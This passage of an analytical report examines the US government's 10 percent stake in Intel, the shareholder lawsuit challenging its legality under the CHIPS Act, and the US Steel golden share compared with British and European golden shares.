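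Rasgon expected Apple to start with small runs of less important chips. Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Apple's suppliers, had predicted that Intel would make M7 processors for the MacBook Air and the entry-level iPad Pro, with mass production by 2027. One of the Journal's sources said the plan covered chips for iPhones as well as Macs, but TSMC is still likely to make most of Apple's processors. A small first order is a sensible way to test a new supplier, but it would also be a fairly cheap way to please a president, so Apple's motive cannot be inferred from the size of the deal.

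### Finding customers and allocating output

When the government finds customers for Intel, for example by asking Apple to use its factories, it puts pressure on the buyers and brings Intel orders that it wants. If the government instead told Intel which customers to serve, it would be putting pressure on Intel, which might have to turn away one buyer to satisfy another.

Suppose Intel could make 10,000 wafers a month on its 14A process, and Apple and a foreign phone company each wanted 8,000. If Lutnick persuaded Apple to place its order, he would be finding Intel a customer. If he told Intel to fill Apple's order first, leaving the foreign company with 2,000, he would be deciding how Intel allocates its wafers between customers.

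The summaries of the Journal's report describe officials finding customers for Intel. They contain no example of an official telling Intel to refuse a buyer, delay an order or serve one company before another. The pressure over packaging in New Mexico comes closest to an instruction to Intel itself, but it concerns what the company builds and where, and Intel still chooses who uses the new capacity.

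There has been little reason for such a dispute at Intel's foundry so far, because it still makes few chips for outside customers and does not have enough orders to have to choose between buyers.

By the autumn, Intel could not make enough of its own processors. Martin (2026), in *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*, reported that Tan said in October he was disappointed Intel had failed to meet strong demand in the third quarter. This shortage would have given the government a good opportunity to ask Intel to supply favoured buyers first.

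The public evidence suggests that Intel is making ordinary commercial choices instead. According to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026), Tan's immediate priority was increasing the supply of server processors. Revenue from data-centre and AI products rose 78 percent from a year earlier, while revenue from the group that includes PC chips fell 5 percent. These figures are consistent with a company responding to demand for AI computing.

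An official could have made a quiet request at one of Tan's monthly meetings without it becoming public, but a large customer that lost its place as a result would have a strong reason to complain. The complaints that have surfaced come from Intel's competitors. People familiar with the concerns of foreign chipmakers with American operations told Reuters that the companies feared officials would steer customers towards Intel. A Commerce official replied that the stake gave Intel a chance to succeed but not "a leg up", and that Lutnick talked to all parties.

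The customers the government brings to Intel could still affect who gets manufacturing capacity later. If Apple and Musk's companies filled most of Intel's advanced capacity, smaller chip designers would have to wait or go elsewhere, even though no official had told Intel to put them last.

### Which events needed the shares

The government did very little that relied on its rights as a shareholder. For each case, the table lists the apparent source of its influence and, separately, the role its shares may have played.

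| Event | Apparent source of influence | Part played by the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Request to Apple, August 2025 | Proposed chip tariff | None needed |
| Nvidia's investment, September 2025 | Nvidia's interest in official goodwill | May have made Intel look safer to back |
| Terafab, April 2026 | Lutnick's meetings with Musk | No clear evidence of any |
| Apple's agreement, May to June 2026 | Tariff talks and repeated lobbying | May have made Apple more willing to engage |
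| Briefings to Commerce | Intel's wish to keep officials friendly | Gave officials another reason to ask |
| Pressure for packaging in New Mexico | Regular contact and past subsidies | None needed |

Where the shares did matter, their effect seems to have come through money and reputation. Intel's executives said they would have had to cut investment sharply over the previous year without the immediate cash from the government deal and the money from Nvidia and SoftBank. But the government could have paid its promised grants early without taking any shares, although Trump might not have agreed to that.

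The deal may also have reassured other investors and customers that the US government would not let Intel fail. A public guarantee or a large defence order could have sent a similar signal, though perhaps a weaker one, because a government that owns shares visibly loses money if the company collapses.

Ownership may have affected the officials themselves most. With the shares it held in June 2026, Commerce gained roughly $290 million on paper for every dollar Intel's share price rose. One of Reuters' sources said Lutnick previously had no vested interest in calls about Intel's manufacturing, and now had an incentive to jump at them. In the post announcing the Apple deal, which the brokerage Interactive Brokers reproduced, Trump wrote that "we decided to help Intel in exchange for 10% of their shares".

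The US government has an unusual advantage as an investor in Intel because it can use public powers to bring the company business. Unlike other shareholders, it can offer a potential customer such as Apple relief from a tariff. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2026) argued that the investment had done well partly because the White House had made sure it did.

The tariff alone cannot explain why officials chose Intel, since TSMC and Samsung also make chips in the United States. The administration wanted an American company at the leading edge, and it might have promoted Intel for that reason even without a stake. It was also willing to use pressure before it invested, as Commerce pushed Intel hard to accept the share deal, according to court documents described by Stan (2026) in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*.

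### Intel's progress and the risk of political favour

Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Journal that Intel appeared to be gaining technical credibility. In his view, each new customer commitment and manufacturing process added to that credibility.

Intel's production figures support him. In July, Intel (2026) told investors that 18A yields (the share of chips that work) were ahead of expectations and that output had risen meaningfully. By October the company had cut 18A costs by 40 percent, according to *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026). The foundry business's quarterly loss of $1.9 billion was smaller than its average of $2.6 billion over the four quarters before the Journal's report.

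The government can take only limited credit for this. Its money helped Intel keep investing, but engineers had to make the process work, and programmes for outside customers were still unfinished in October. The customers Lutnick courted have so far raised confidence in Intel more than they have increased its factory revenue.

Scott Lincicome, a trade lawyer at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries about the precedent the White House set by involving itself in the decisions of companies such as Apple and Nvidia. He thinks the precedent would be especially bad if Intel failed to fix its foundry. A customer that chose Intel for political reasons could get late or faulty chips, and the better manufacturer would lose the order.

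Lincicome also sees a danger for Tan, arguing that being the government's favourite helps only while a company does well and that politicians have short timelines. A foundry customer may need years to design a chip for a new process and bring it into production. The share agreement does not oblige Commerce to keep finding customers for Intel during that time, and a later administration could stop while still owning the shares.

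## Whether the Intel stake is lawful, and the US stakes that followed

The Commerce Department's rights at Intel depend on the share agreement being valid. On 5 March 2026 Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, asked Delaware's Court of Chancery to declare the agreement void and cancel the government's shares and warrants. The defendants are Intel's directors, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the department. In *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, Paisner (2026) argues that no law let Commerce acquire the stock and that Intel got nothing of real value for it. He also alleges that the board gave in to threats and that the voting commitment benefited the directors personally.

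### The case in federal court

Most of the case is a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. The board normally decides whether a company sues, so Paisner must show that asking Intel's directors to sue would have been futile. Delaware courts accept this if at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially, for example because they would probably be personally liable. Eleven of the 12 directors in office when Paisner sued had been on the board when it approved the deal, but approving it does not by itself disqualify them. Intel could win on this point without the court ruling on whether the government may own the shares.

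The case is now before Judge Richard Andrews in the US District Court for the District of Delaware. Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department moved it there on 10 April under a law that lets federal agencies and officers move suits against them from state to federal court. Intel and the department filed separate motions to dismiss on 21 May, according to the docket in Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026).

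As of 5 December 2026, the judge was due to hear the case on 10 December, according to Stan. On a motion to dismiss, a judge normally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether the law would then provide a remedy. If Andrews rejects the motions, the case will continue, but Paisner will still have to prove the facts.

### The power to make "other transactions"

The dispute over legal authority depends on a few general words in the CHIPS Act. Section 4659(a)(1) of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, *Additional authorities*, allows the Commerce Secretary to make contracts, grants and "other transactions as may be necessary", on terms the secretary considers appropriate. An "other transaction" is an agreement that does not have to follow the ordinary rules for federal contracts and grants. Congress first gave this power to NASA in 1958.

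The Justice Department, which is defending Commerce, argues that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the Intel arrangement, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). Neither the "other transactions" clause nor the clause letting the secretary set terms mentions stock, so "expressly" seems too strong. The government can more plausibly argue that handing over shares is one of the terms the secretary may choose.

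Another clause, section 4659(a)(3) of the U.S. Code, helps the government because it lets Commerce require a company to make payments to the department as a condition of receiving support. A company could arguably make such a payment in stock. Intel's original grant agreement had also promised the government part of its factories' cash flow, and if Commerce could ask for that, it might seem odd that it could not ask for stock. Paisner could answer that a share of cash flow is only money, while common stock makes the government a part-owner with votes.

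The word "necessary" is a problem for the government because Commerce had already agreed to fund Intel's factories without taking shares, which suggests that the programme could work without them. But courts sometimes read "necessary" to mean "useful", and officials could argue that the stake gave taxpayers a return and made Intel more stable.

Critics also point to laws in which Congress clearly allowed agencies to buy shares. Tierney contrasts the Intel deal with the 2008 bank rescue, which Congress explicitly authorized. Taylor-Kale (2026) adds in *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground* that Congress has given only a few agencies the power to take equity, including the International Development Finance Corporation and the Small Business Administration. If general wording about agreements were enough, Congress would have had less need to write those specific permissions.

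While Congress was considering the CHIPS Act, senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed an amendment that would have required equity investments of this kind, but Congress did not adopt it. Tierney, who thinks the deal probably broke the law, counts this against the government. It is fairly weak evidence, because legislators can reject a requirement and still leave an agency free to make such investments. Tierney also quotes Peter Harrell's contrary view that the government has "colorable" authority to take stakes in companies, meaning authority it can plausibly defend in court.

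The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 sets a stricter test but probably does not apply to Intel. It lets an agency "establish or acquire a corporation to act as an agency" only if a law specifically authorizes this. In 1998 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the Federal Communications Commission had broken this rule by having two corporations set up to run its subsidy programmes for schools and rural health care.

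Commerce owns a small minority of Intel's shares, and Intel still makes and sells chips for its own profit, so Commerce has not acquired the company in that sense. Paisner's complaint does not rely on the 1945 act. The act would become a greater obstacle if the government bought a majority of Intel or used the company to run a public programme such as rationing computing power.

### The AIG litigation

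The closest precedent is the rescue of the insurer AIG. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion and demanded a stake of about 79.9 percent. Starr International, a large shareholder led by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued the United States.

In 2015 Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the government had taken its AIG stock illegally. The Federal Reserve Act let the central bank lend money in an emergency and charge interest, but Wheeler held that neither this provision nor the bank's general power to do whatever its work required let it demand ownership of the borrower. He still awarded nothing to Starr, an AIG shareholder, because without the loan AIG would probably have gone bankrupt and left its shareholders with little or nothing.

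A federal appeals court threw out the ruling on the stock in 2017. It held that any claim over the new shares belonged to AIG, so Starr could not bring it on its own behalf. AIG's board had already decided not to sue. The appeals court did not settle whether the Federal Reserve had authority to take the stock, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Wheeler's reasoning supports Paisner's argument, since Commerce is also relying on general powers to justify acquiring shares. But an appeals court threw out Wheeler's ruling, so no court has to follow it, and the CHIPS Act gives the Commerce Secretary more freedom over terms than the central bank had under its lending law.

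The appeals decision helps explain why Paisner sued mainly on Intel's behalf. That avoids Starr's mistake, but Paisner now has to show why Intel's board should not control the case. The complaint includes one direct claim, that the voting commitment diluted the votes of other shareholders. This claim may be vulnerable because Delaware courts usually treat dilution as an injury to the company.

AIG's shareholders won no money because they would have been worse off without the rescue. That reasoning hardly applies to Intel, which already had a contract for the grants. Paisner also wants the court to cancel the shares, which does not require showing how much money Intel lost.

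### What Intel received for the shares

Paisner argues that Commerce paid for the stock with money Intel had already earned or had a right to receive. In December 2024 David Zinsner, Intel's finance chief, told investors that the grant contract was "ironclad". Trump posted that the government had paid "ZERO" for the stock.

The complaint's own figures weaken its argument as it applies to the factory grant. By late June 2025 Intel had requested $850 million that it had earned but not yet received. About $4.8 billion more of the grant was also unpaid, and most of that probably depended on future milestones. The share agreement gave Intel that money early and freed the company from profit-sharing. Intel's lawyers list the immediate release of the grants among the gains the board won.

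Paisner's case is stronger on Secure Enclave. Intel agreed to give the government shares as that money arrived, but the government promised only to make the payments on the programme's existing terms. Because the administration had put CHIPS payments on hold, its fresh commitment may still have had some value to Intel, which was short of cash.

Delaware law makes it hard to challenge the price of newly issued stock. A company may issue shares in return for "any benefit to the corporation", and the board's valuation of that benefit is conclusive unless there was actual fraud. The complaint also claims waste, which requires Paisner to show that the exchange was so one-sided that no sensible businessperson could have thought it fair. That is difficult because the deal gave Intel early access to billions of dollars.

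One filing in the case cites Intel's accounts, which valued each of the first 275 million shares at $5.81 when the market price was $24.80, according to Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* (2026). The lower figure probably reflects how accountants divided the government's money among the shares, the warrants and other parts of the deal. It is not the amount of cash Intel received per share.

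A ruling against the government would cost it a great deal, although less than it would have in June. In late October Intel's stock had its worst day since 1974, and on 27 November it closed at $57.40. At that price, the roughly 290 million shares Commerce held in June were worth about $16.6 billion. TechSpot's estimate of close to $25 billion includes the shares still in escrow.

### The warning to Intel's board

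Intel's internal notes and board minutes, which WIRED reported in November 2026, show that the Commerce Department pushed Intel hard. David Shapiro, a lawyer for the department, called Intel's finance chief in August 2025 and warned against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Shapiro added that Trump expected to announce the deal that Friday.

Intel's directors received a summary of Shapiro's remarks. Shapiro had acknowledged that the board was free to refuse, but said rejection would "have consequences" that Shapiro could not predict. Stan also reports that Shapiro told Intel to weigh the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. So before the government owned any shares, a Commerce official was presenting help with customers as a reason to accept the deal.

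The minutes record that the board did not find the economic terms attractive "in their current form". It approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers say the board negotiated and obtained better terms. They also say the agreement benefited both sides, according to Rosciglione (2026) in *Trump Team’s Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court*.

Both accounts could be partly true. A board that dislikes the current terms may be preparing to bargain, and Paisner's own complaint alleges that the directors negotiated for the voting commitment. But even if they could improve some terms, they may not have been able to refuse the deal safely. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, whom Rosciglione quotes, called the episode "straight-up coercion".

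Even if Intel acted under pressure, the contract might survive, because an improper threat usually lets the threatened party choose whether to cancel, and Intel has chosen to defend the agreement. Paisner therefore also argues that the directors breached their duty of loyalty by yielding to the pressure. Trump, who had demanded Tan's resignation, later said Tan had come to the White House "wanting to keep his job". According to Paisner, the other directors had reason to fear similar attacks and put their own reputations ahead of the company.

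The argument is stronger for Tan than for the other directors, whom Trump had not attacked by name. To win the loyalty claim, Paisner would have to show that the directors were protecting themselves. A director who approved the deal because Intel might lose grants or face government hostility was arguably looking after the company. Paisner also says that Skadden, the law firm advising Intel, had a conflict of interest because it had promised the administration $100 million of free legal work, some of it for Commerce.

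The government has no reported stake in Nvidia, but in November 2026 Trump publicly urged its board to rehire Jensen Huang as chief executive, Rosciglione reports. The company did so, though Trump's post alone does not show why the board acted.

### Who gained from the voting commitment

Paisner says the voting commitment gave Intel's directors a benefit that no other shareholder received, because it made them harder to replace. According to the filing that Bloomberg Government described, the commitment probably makes a successful campaign to replace them impossible. That is an exaggeration, because opponents would need only somewhat more than half of the other shareholders' votes.

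Intel's general defence is that the board struck a good bargain for the company. The government's promise to vote with the board also benefits other shareholders, since it stops officials from using the government's votes for political ends. But Paisner points out that Intel could have issued non-voting shares, which would have kept the government out of director elections just as well without adding to the directors' support.

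If the court struck down only the voting commitment and left the shares in place, the government would gain more control over Intel, because Commerce could vote nearly 6 percent of the company as it liked. That is one reason Paisner asks the court to cancel the shares as well.

It is less clear what would happen to the original grant conditions if the court cancelled the whole deal. Paisner's list of remedies does not mention them. The share agreement released Intel from most of its duties under the factory grant, so the government could argue that they should return if the agreement is void. Commerce might then lose its shares but regain the stronger control over Intel's factories that it gave up in 2025.

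### When a state-owned company counts as the state

How much control a government has over a company can change the company's legal position. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the national passenger railway, was part of the government under free speech law. The Court reasoned that Congress had created Amtrak by statute to serve public goals and that the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. Intel is far from meeting that test, because Commerce cannot appoint any of its directors.

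Patent law may set a lower bar. A company accused of infringing a patent can ask the Patent Trial and Appeal Board to cancel it, which is often cheaper than challenging it in court. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that federal agencies were not "persons" under the patent statute and so could not use these proceedings.

In March 2026 John Squires, the director of the US patent office, extended this idea to a company partly owned by a state. He rejected a challenge by Tianma Microelectronics to a patent held by LG Display, noting that the Chinese government owned at least 10 percent of Tianma. According to Bloomberg Government's *Intel’s Deal With Trump Threatens Its Patent Defense Strategy* (2026), Squires said the rule would also apply to the US government.

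Intel has filed about 275 of these challenges since 2011, so losing access to them could be expensive. But according to a footnote in the ruling, the percentage a government owns does not necessarily decide the matter. Tom Krause, a former top lawyer at the patent office, thought Squires could reasonably exclude a company that a government truly controlled, but he expected Intel to be able to show that it was not controlled in this way.

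The voting commitment would help Intel show this, as would Lutnick's description of the planned stake as "not governance", which Bloomberg Law reported in *US Seeks Intel Stake Without Governance Rights, Lutnick Says* (2025). A patent owner could counter with Trump's boast that the United States "fully owns and controls 10%" of Intel, and with Intel's regular briefings for the Commerce Department. Informal influence does not appear in the share agreement but might still count as evidence of control.

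McCoy Smith, a former Intel lawyer, suggested that the same reasoning could extend to Nvidia and AMD. The government owns no stock in either company, but they give it 15 percent of their revenue from AI chip sales in China in return for export licences. The Tianma case was still pending in March, and Squires would not comment on whether the ruling covered Intel.

The government's stake in Intel has not stopped the patent office from opposing the company either. In a separate dispute, the office urged the Supreme Court to reject Intel and Google's challenge to its practice of refusing patent reviews because of related lawsuits, as Law360's *Gov't Urges Justices To Reject Google, Intel Fight Over Fintiv* reported.

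### Later stakes in chip companies

The government has invested in other companies despite the doubts over the Intel deal. By July 2026 the administration had made about 30 equity deals, according to Taylor-Kale. Many were in mining and materials, and the Intel deal was by far the largest in semiconductors, as CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* notes.

In December 2025 the Commerce Department signed a letter of intent to invest up to $150 million of CHIPS Act money in xLight in return for shares. xLight is an American startup developing a new laser light source for the lithography machines that print advanced chips. Pat Gelsinger, Tan's predecessor at Intel, is its executive chairman. In July 2026 the department followed with seven letters of intent for chip-related companies, worth $874 million in total.

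Together these commitments come to about $1.02 billion, roughly 12 percent of the $8.87 billion in the Intel agreement. But the same sum can buy a much larger percentage of a startup than of Intel, and a young company that depends on federal money may find it harder to refuse a request for a board seat or a veto.

The amounts alone do not show how much control the government will get. A letter of intent normally comes before the binding contract, which could give Commerce anything from non-voting stock to approval rights over a sale of the company. A stake in xLight would give the government influence over a supplier of chipmaking equipment, which is several steps away from deciding who receives finished chips.

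Only part of Paisner's case would threaten these deals. If a court held that the CHIPS Act never allows Commerce to take stock, every stake that depends on that act would be in doubt. The complaint about payment would be weaker here, because a company that receives a new award in exchange for new shares is not giving up stock for money the government already owed it.

### Congress and federal shareholding

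Congress could settle much of the argument by passing a law. Employ America's *Evaluating a new tool* says the recent federal stakes lack explicit congressional authorization. In July 2026 legislators were considering whether to provide it through the Defense Production Act, which lets the president support industries important to national defence. The act was due for renewal by 30 September, and one proposed update would formally allow the president to take equity stakes.

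New authority to buy shares would not automatically remove the legal doubt about the Intel deal, which Commerce made under the CHIPS Act. Such authority usually covers only future purchases, so Congress would probably have to approve that deal as well.

Taylor-Kale, a former Pentagon official, supports government stakes in some defence-related industries but wants Congress to define when agencies may buy them. She also wants the law to prohibit conflicts of interest and prevent political favouritism. Congress could go further and specify what kind of shares an agency may hold, how it must vote them and when it must sell.

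Because Commerce can amend the share agreement to fit a later statute, rules of this kind could apply to the Intel stake too. Congress could even forbid the department from voting its shares.

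## The US Steel golden share and its predecessors

US Steel's golden share is the closest American model for a government veto over how a manufacturer runs its factories. The government received the share in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel took over the company. The Commerce Department's agreement with Intel, signed two months later, contains no comparable veto.

### How the takeover produced the share

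Nippon Steel offered $55 a share for US Steel in December 2023, about 40 percent above the market price. The United Steelworkers union opposed the sale, and so did both Joe Biden and Donald Trump during the 2024 election campaign. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign takeovers, found a risk to national security but could not agree on how to reduce it. Biden prohibited the deal in January 2025.

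Trump had the committee review the takeover again. On 13 June he signed an order, the White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* (2025), which kept the prohibition unless the companies signed a national security agreement and complied with it. They signed one the same day, according to US Steel's *Form 8-K* (2025), and completed the takeover on 18 June. As part of the arrangement, US Steel issued the government one share of Class G preferred stock, which carries no right to profits.

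The government obtained this share in exchange for allowing the sale. Its power to set conditions comes from Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which covers foreign investment in American businesses. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* (2026), an unsigned article in the Harvard Law Review, argues that the golden share is legally sound. Courts cannot review a president's finding that a takeover threatens national security, and the law expressly lets CFIUS impose and enforce conditions. A company can still challenge the process as unfair, as a federal appeals court held in *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), but the article describes no sign of unfairness here.

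That is a firmer basis than the general power to make "other transactions" that Commerce relies on for its Intel stake. But golden shares are new for CFIUS. David Plotinsky, who once led the Justice Department's foreign investment reviews, told S&P Global that the government does not normally get shares in companies it reviews. Section 721 also gives the government no general power to demand a golden share from an American chipmaker that no foreign buyer is trying to acquire.

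### Who exercises the share

US Steel's charter gives the consent rights to Trump by name. While he is president, the company needs written consent from him or a person he designates. At any other time, it needs consent from the Treasury and Commerce departments. The White House said the share belongs to "whoever the president is", but Spotlight PA (2025) pointed out that the wording is specific to Trump. The difference may be small in practice, since a later president could usually tell the two departments what to do.

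In *Letter of November 20, 2025*, Trump (2025) gave the consent rights to William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade. Trump also used the share's right to appoint one director, choosing David Shapiro, chief counsel of Commerce's Investment Accelerator. Shapiro appears to be the Commerce lawyer who had pressed Intel to accept its share deal three months earlier. Unlike at US Steel, Commerce has no director on Intel's board.

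Nippon wanted the share's powers to end after three or four years, but Trump's officials insisted on making them permanent, according to The Daily Upside. Some of the vetoes nevertheless have end dates.

### What US Steel needs permission to do

Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the ten-item consent clause from the charter that US Steel adopted for the takeover. The company has since restated its charter, and Trump's November letter places the consent rights in a different article.

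| Decision that needs consent | Limits and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Changing the charter | Changes that the security agreement provides for |
| Changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or moving its legal home outside the United States | None listed |
| Reducing, waiving or delaying promised investments | Depends on the company getting permits quickly |
| Closing, idling or selling a plant | Ends in June 2027 for Granite City and June 2035 for other plants; temporary idling and events beyond the company's control are exempt |
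| Departing from the Treasury and Commerce departments' recommendations on trade actions | None listed |
| Making a material acquisition of a US business that competes with US Steel or its suppliers | None listed |
| Selling steel far below the market price | Applies when the average spot price over six months is under 85 percent of a published index |
| Taking direct financial aid from the Japanese government | Commercial loans from state lenders and research aid in Japan are exempt |
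| Cutting employees' base salaries | Ends in June 2030 |
| Making material changes to US sourcing of raw materials and steel | Changes meant to benefit the company, its operations or its customers are exempt |

The price rule restricts daily business the most. If the index for a type of steel averaged $800 a ton over six months, US Steel would need consent to sell that steel on the spot market at an average below $680. The sourcing rule is less restrictive because its exception would allow almost any change a sensible company would want to make. The pay clause only prevents cuts to base salaries and gives no power to reject a pay rise, although Techdirt describes the list as covering executive pay.

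None of the ten items concerns which customers US Steel serves. The company can sell all its output to one carmaker and nothing to another without anyone's approval, as long as its prices stay above the floor.

### The charter and the security agreement

If US Steel sold a plant without the required consent, its charter would make the sale "null and void", and the buyer would not own the plant. This remedy works well against sales, acquisitions and charter changes, which depend on legal documents, but less well when a company just stops doing something. If US Steel shut down a furnace, a court could declare that the decision had no legal effect, but the government would also need an order requiring the company to relight it.

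The national security agreement is a contract between the companies and the government. It is confidential, as the law firm Weil notes, so the public knows its contents mainly from the companies' statements. US Steel's filing describes about $11 billion of new investment by 2028, along with commitments on governance, domestic production and trade. According to the Harvard Law Review article, US Steel must also maintain its American production capacity and have US citizens on its board and in key management jobs.

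The charter backs some of these promises with vetoes, most clearly the investment plan. Argus Media's *Nippon adopts terms for US Steel purchase* (2025) breaks down $10.8 billion of the plan by site, including $3.1 billion at Gary Works in Indiana, $3 billion at Big River in Arkansas and $1 billion for a new mill whose location Nippon had yet to choose. The agreement obliges the companies to make the investments, and the charter stops US Steel from cutting or delaying them without consent.

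Fortune (2025) reported that Nippon had confirmed Washington could block transfers of production and jobs out of the country, but the source of this right is less clear. The charter's ten items do not mention such transfers separately, so the right probably comes from the security agreement. The veto over closing plants would let Washington block many of these moves anyway.

If the companies break the agreement, the government can ask a court to enforce it under Section 721. Trump's order also permits the takeover only while they comply, so a serious breach could put Nippon's ownership of US Steel at risk, though that would be a drastic response to a late construction project.

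Sarah Bauerle Danzman, writing for the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, asked how the government would make Nippon spend the promised money if business turned bad. She considered the government's enforcement options relatively weak, while the Harvard article describes the rights as enforceable. The government has legal remedies, but neither a penalty nor a forced sale would get a mill built if the company had run short of cash.

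### The dispute over Granite City

US Steel tested the arrangement within three months. In early September 2025 it told the 800 workers at Granite City Works in Illinois that operations there would stop in November. The plant was processing steel slabs, and the company wanted to move that work to Gary Works and keep its slab operations near Pittsburgh running, according to SteelOrbis' *US Steel decides to keep Granite City Works operating*. It planned to keep paying the Granite City workers.

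The union said this broke the promise to keep the plant running until 2027, CBT News reported. US Steel could have replied that the idling was temporary, which the charter allows, but the dispute never went to court. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told US Steel's chief executive, Dave Burritt, by phone that he would not let operations cease, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Fortune (2025). On 19 September US Steel announced that it would keep sending slabs to Granite City.

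Accounts differ on whether the government used the veto. The Harvard article says the administration exercised it. *Trump officials blocked US Steel from stopping work at plant* (2025), on the website Mining.com, reports that Lutnick told Burritt Trump was invoking the share, while Fortune reports that Lutnick said Trump would use it. The White House said it had intervened "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", in a statement carried by Transport Topics (2025). That suggests officials stopped the plan by threatening to use the share.

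The distinction matters less than it might seem, because the charter requires US Steel to obtain written consent before it acts, so the president does not need to issue a veto. Once Lutnick had made clear that the company would not get consent, it could go ahead only by arguing that the clause did not cover its plan. Its opponent in that dispute would have been a government that also sets tariffs on imported steel.

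US Steel said only that it had found "a solution" and did not explain its reversal, as Value the Markets' *US Steel changes course and will keep processing raw steel* noted. The timing makes Lutnick's call the most likely cause. Nikki Budzinski, an Illinois congresswoman, also credited pressure on the company, so the golden share may not have been the only influence.

In December U.S. Steel began restarting one of Granite City's two blast furnaces. The company's *U. S. Steel to Restart Granite City’s Blast Furnace B* (2025) attributes the decision to customer demand and ordinary business planning. The consent clause would not have let the government order the restart.

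The golden share also doesn't stop US Steel from moving jobs to non-union plants inside the United States, one of the union's main worries, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg Law article. The veto over closures would stop the company from emptying an older plant completely, but the company could send new work elsewhere.

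### Britain's privatisations

Britain made golden shares common in the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher's government was selling state companies and wanted to keep some say over their future. The government usually held a single "special share" with a face value of £1. Most of these shares protected a company's independence, for example by preventing any one investor from holding more than 15 percent of the votes. They rarely gave ministers a say over factories or prices, so the US Steel share goes well beyond most British ones.

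Ministers did not always use the power when a buyer appeared. A special share was meant to protect the carmaker Jaguar from takeover until the end of 1990, but the government waived it in 1989 and Ford bought the company.

Britoil, a North Sea oil company, shows how a government can use a veto to bargain. When BP bid for it in late 1987, the Treasury held a special share that let it outvote all other shareholders if a buyer tried to take control. BP bought most of the stock anyway. The Treasury agreed not to use its votes after BP gave assurances about Britoil's future, including its operations in Scotland.

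Many British golden shares have since lapsed. The government gave up the one in British Telecom in 1997, but kept its special shares in some defence companies. Its share in BAE Systems, the country's largest arms manufacturer, means the company needs the government's consent to change rules that limit any foreign holding to 15 percent of the votes and require most directors to be British. The government has a similar share in Rolls-Royce, which makes jet engines and the reactors for Britain's nuclear submarines. Neither share gives the government a general right to choose the company's customers, and Britain controls arms exports through licences instead.

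### The limits set by the European Court of Justice

Golden shares spread across Europe as other countries privatised industries, and the European Commission challenged many of them in court. The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, decided the first major group of cases in June 2002. It held that government vetoes over share purchases and company decisions can restrict the free movement of capital, which EU law protects. An investor in Germany may be less willing to buy into a French company if French ministers can block the purchase or overrule later decisions about its assets.

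A government can still justify such a restriction if it protects an important public interest and goes no further than necessary. The court also expects the government to set clear criteria, so that investors know when it may refuse, and to let them challenge the decision before a judge.

France failed this test over its golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. The court accepted that France had a legitimate interest in secure oil supplies, but objected that ministers could block large share purchases and the sale of certain assets without having to apply precise criteria. Belgium won its case over gas companies on the same day. Its minister could object only to decisions about specific strategic assets such as pipelines, had to give reasons within a short deadline, and could be challenged in court.

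In 2003 the court also ruled against Britain over the airport operator BAA. The government argued that its special share was just a term in the company's constitution that any private shareholder might negotiate. The court disagreed because a state had created the restriction, which discouraged investment from other member countries. This reasoning would make it hard for an EU government to avoid the rules by putting a veto in a chipmaker's charter instead of a statute.

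Golden shares in defence companies have more legal protection, because the EU treaties let member states take measures they consider necessary for essential security interests connected with arms production. That exception helps explain why Britain's golden shares in defence companies outlasted many of its others. Britain has since left the EU.

These rulings do not bind the United States, but US Steel's consent clause is closer to the French system that the court rejected than to the Belgian one it upheld, in that it sets no criteria for refusing a request and no deadline for answering one. The Harvard article describes this flexibility as an advantage, since the company can try to persuade officials to allow a particular decision. The flexibility also makes it harder for the company to predict what officials will do.

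### Can a veto make a company act?

Critics of golden shares can object that a veto only lets a government block decisions. The president can stop US Steel from closing a plant but cannot use the consent clause to make it develop better steel. The objection would be more serious at a chipmaker, because governments mostly want chipmakers to build new factories and improve their manufacturing processes.

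The US Steel charter forbids the company to depart from an existing plan without the government's consent, which gives the government some power to compel spending. If a company has promised to spend $3 billion on a plant and needs permission to spend less, refusing permission has much the same effect as ordering it to spend the money, as long as it can afford to. But someone has to negotiate the plan first, and the government cannot add another $1 billion later by refusing consent.

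The item on trade actions comes closer to a power of command. Under it, US Steel needs consent to disregard a government recommendation, so officials can make a new recommendation and the company must normally carry it out. The same drafting could work in other areas. For instance, a chipmaker's charter could forbid it to depart from official recommendations on factory security, which would give the government a continuing power to issue instructions. The company would have to agree in advance, and few boards would do so without getting something valuable in return.

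A government can also use a veto to get something it has no right to demand, as the Treasury did with Britoil. If a chipmaker wanted to close an old factory, officials could withhold consent until it agreed to expand another one. This works only when the company wants to do something that needs the government's consent.

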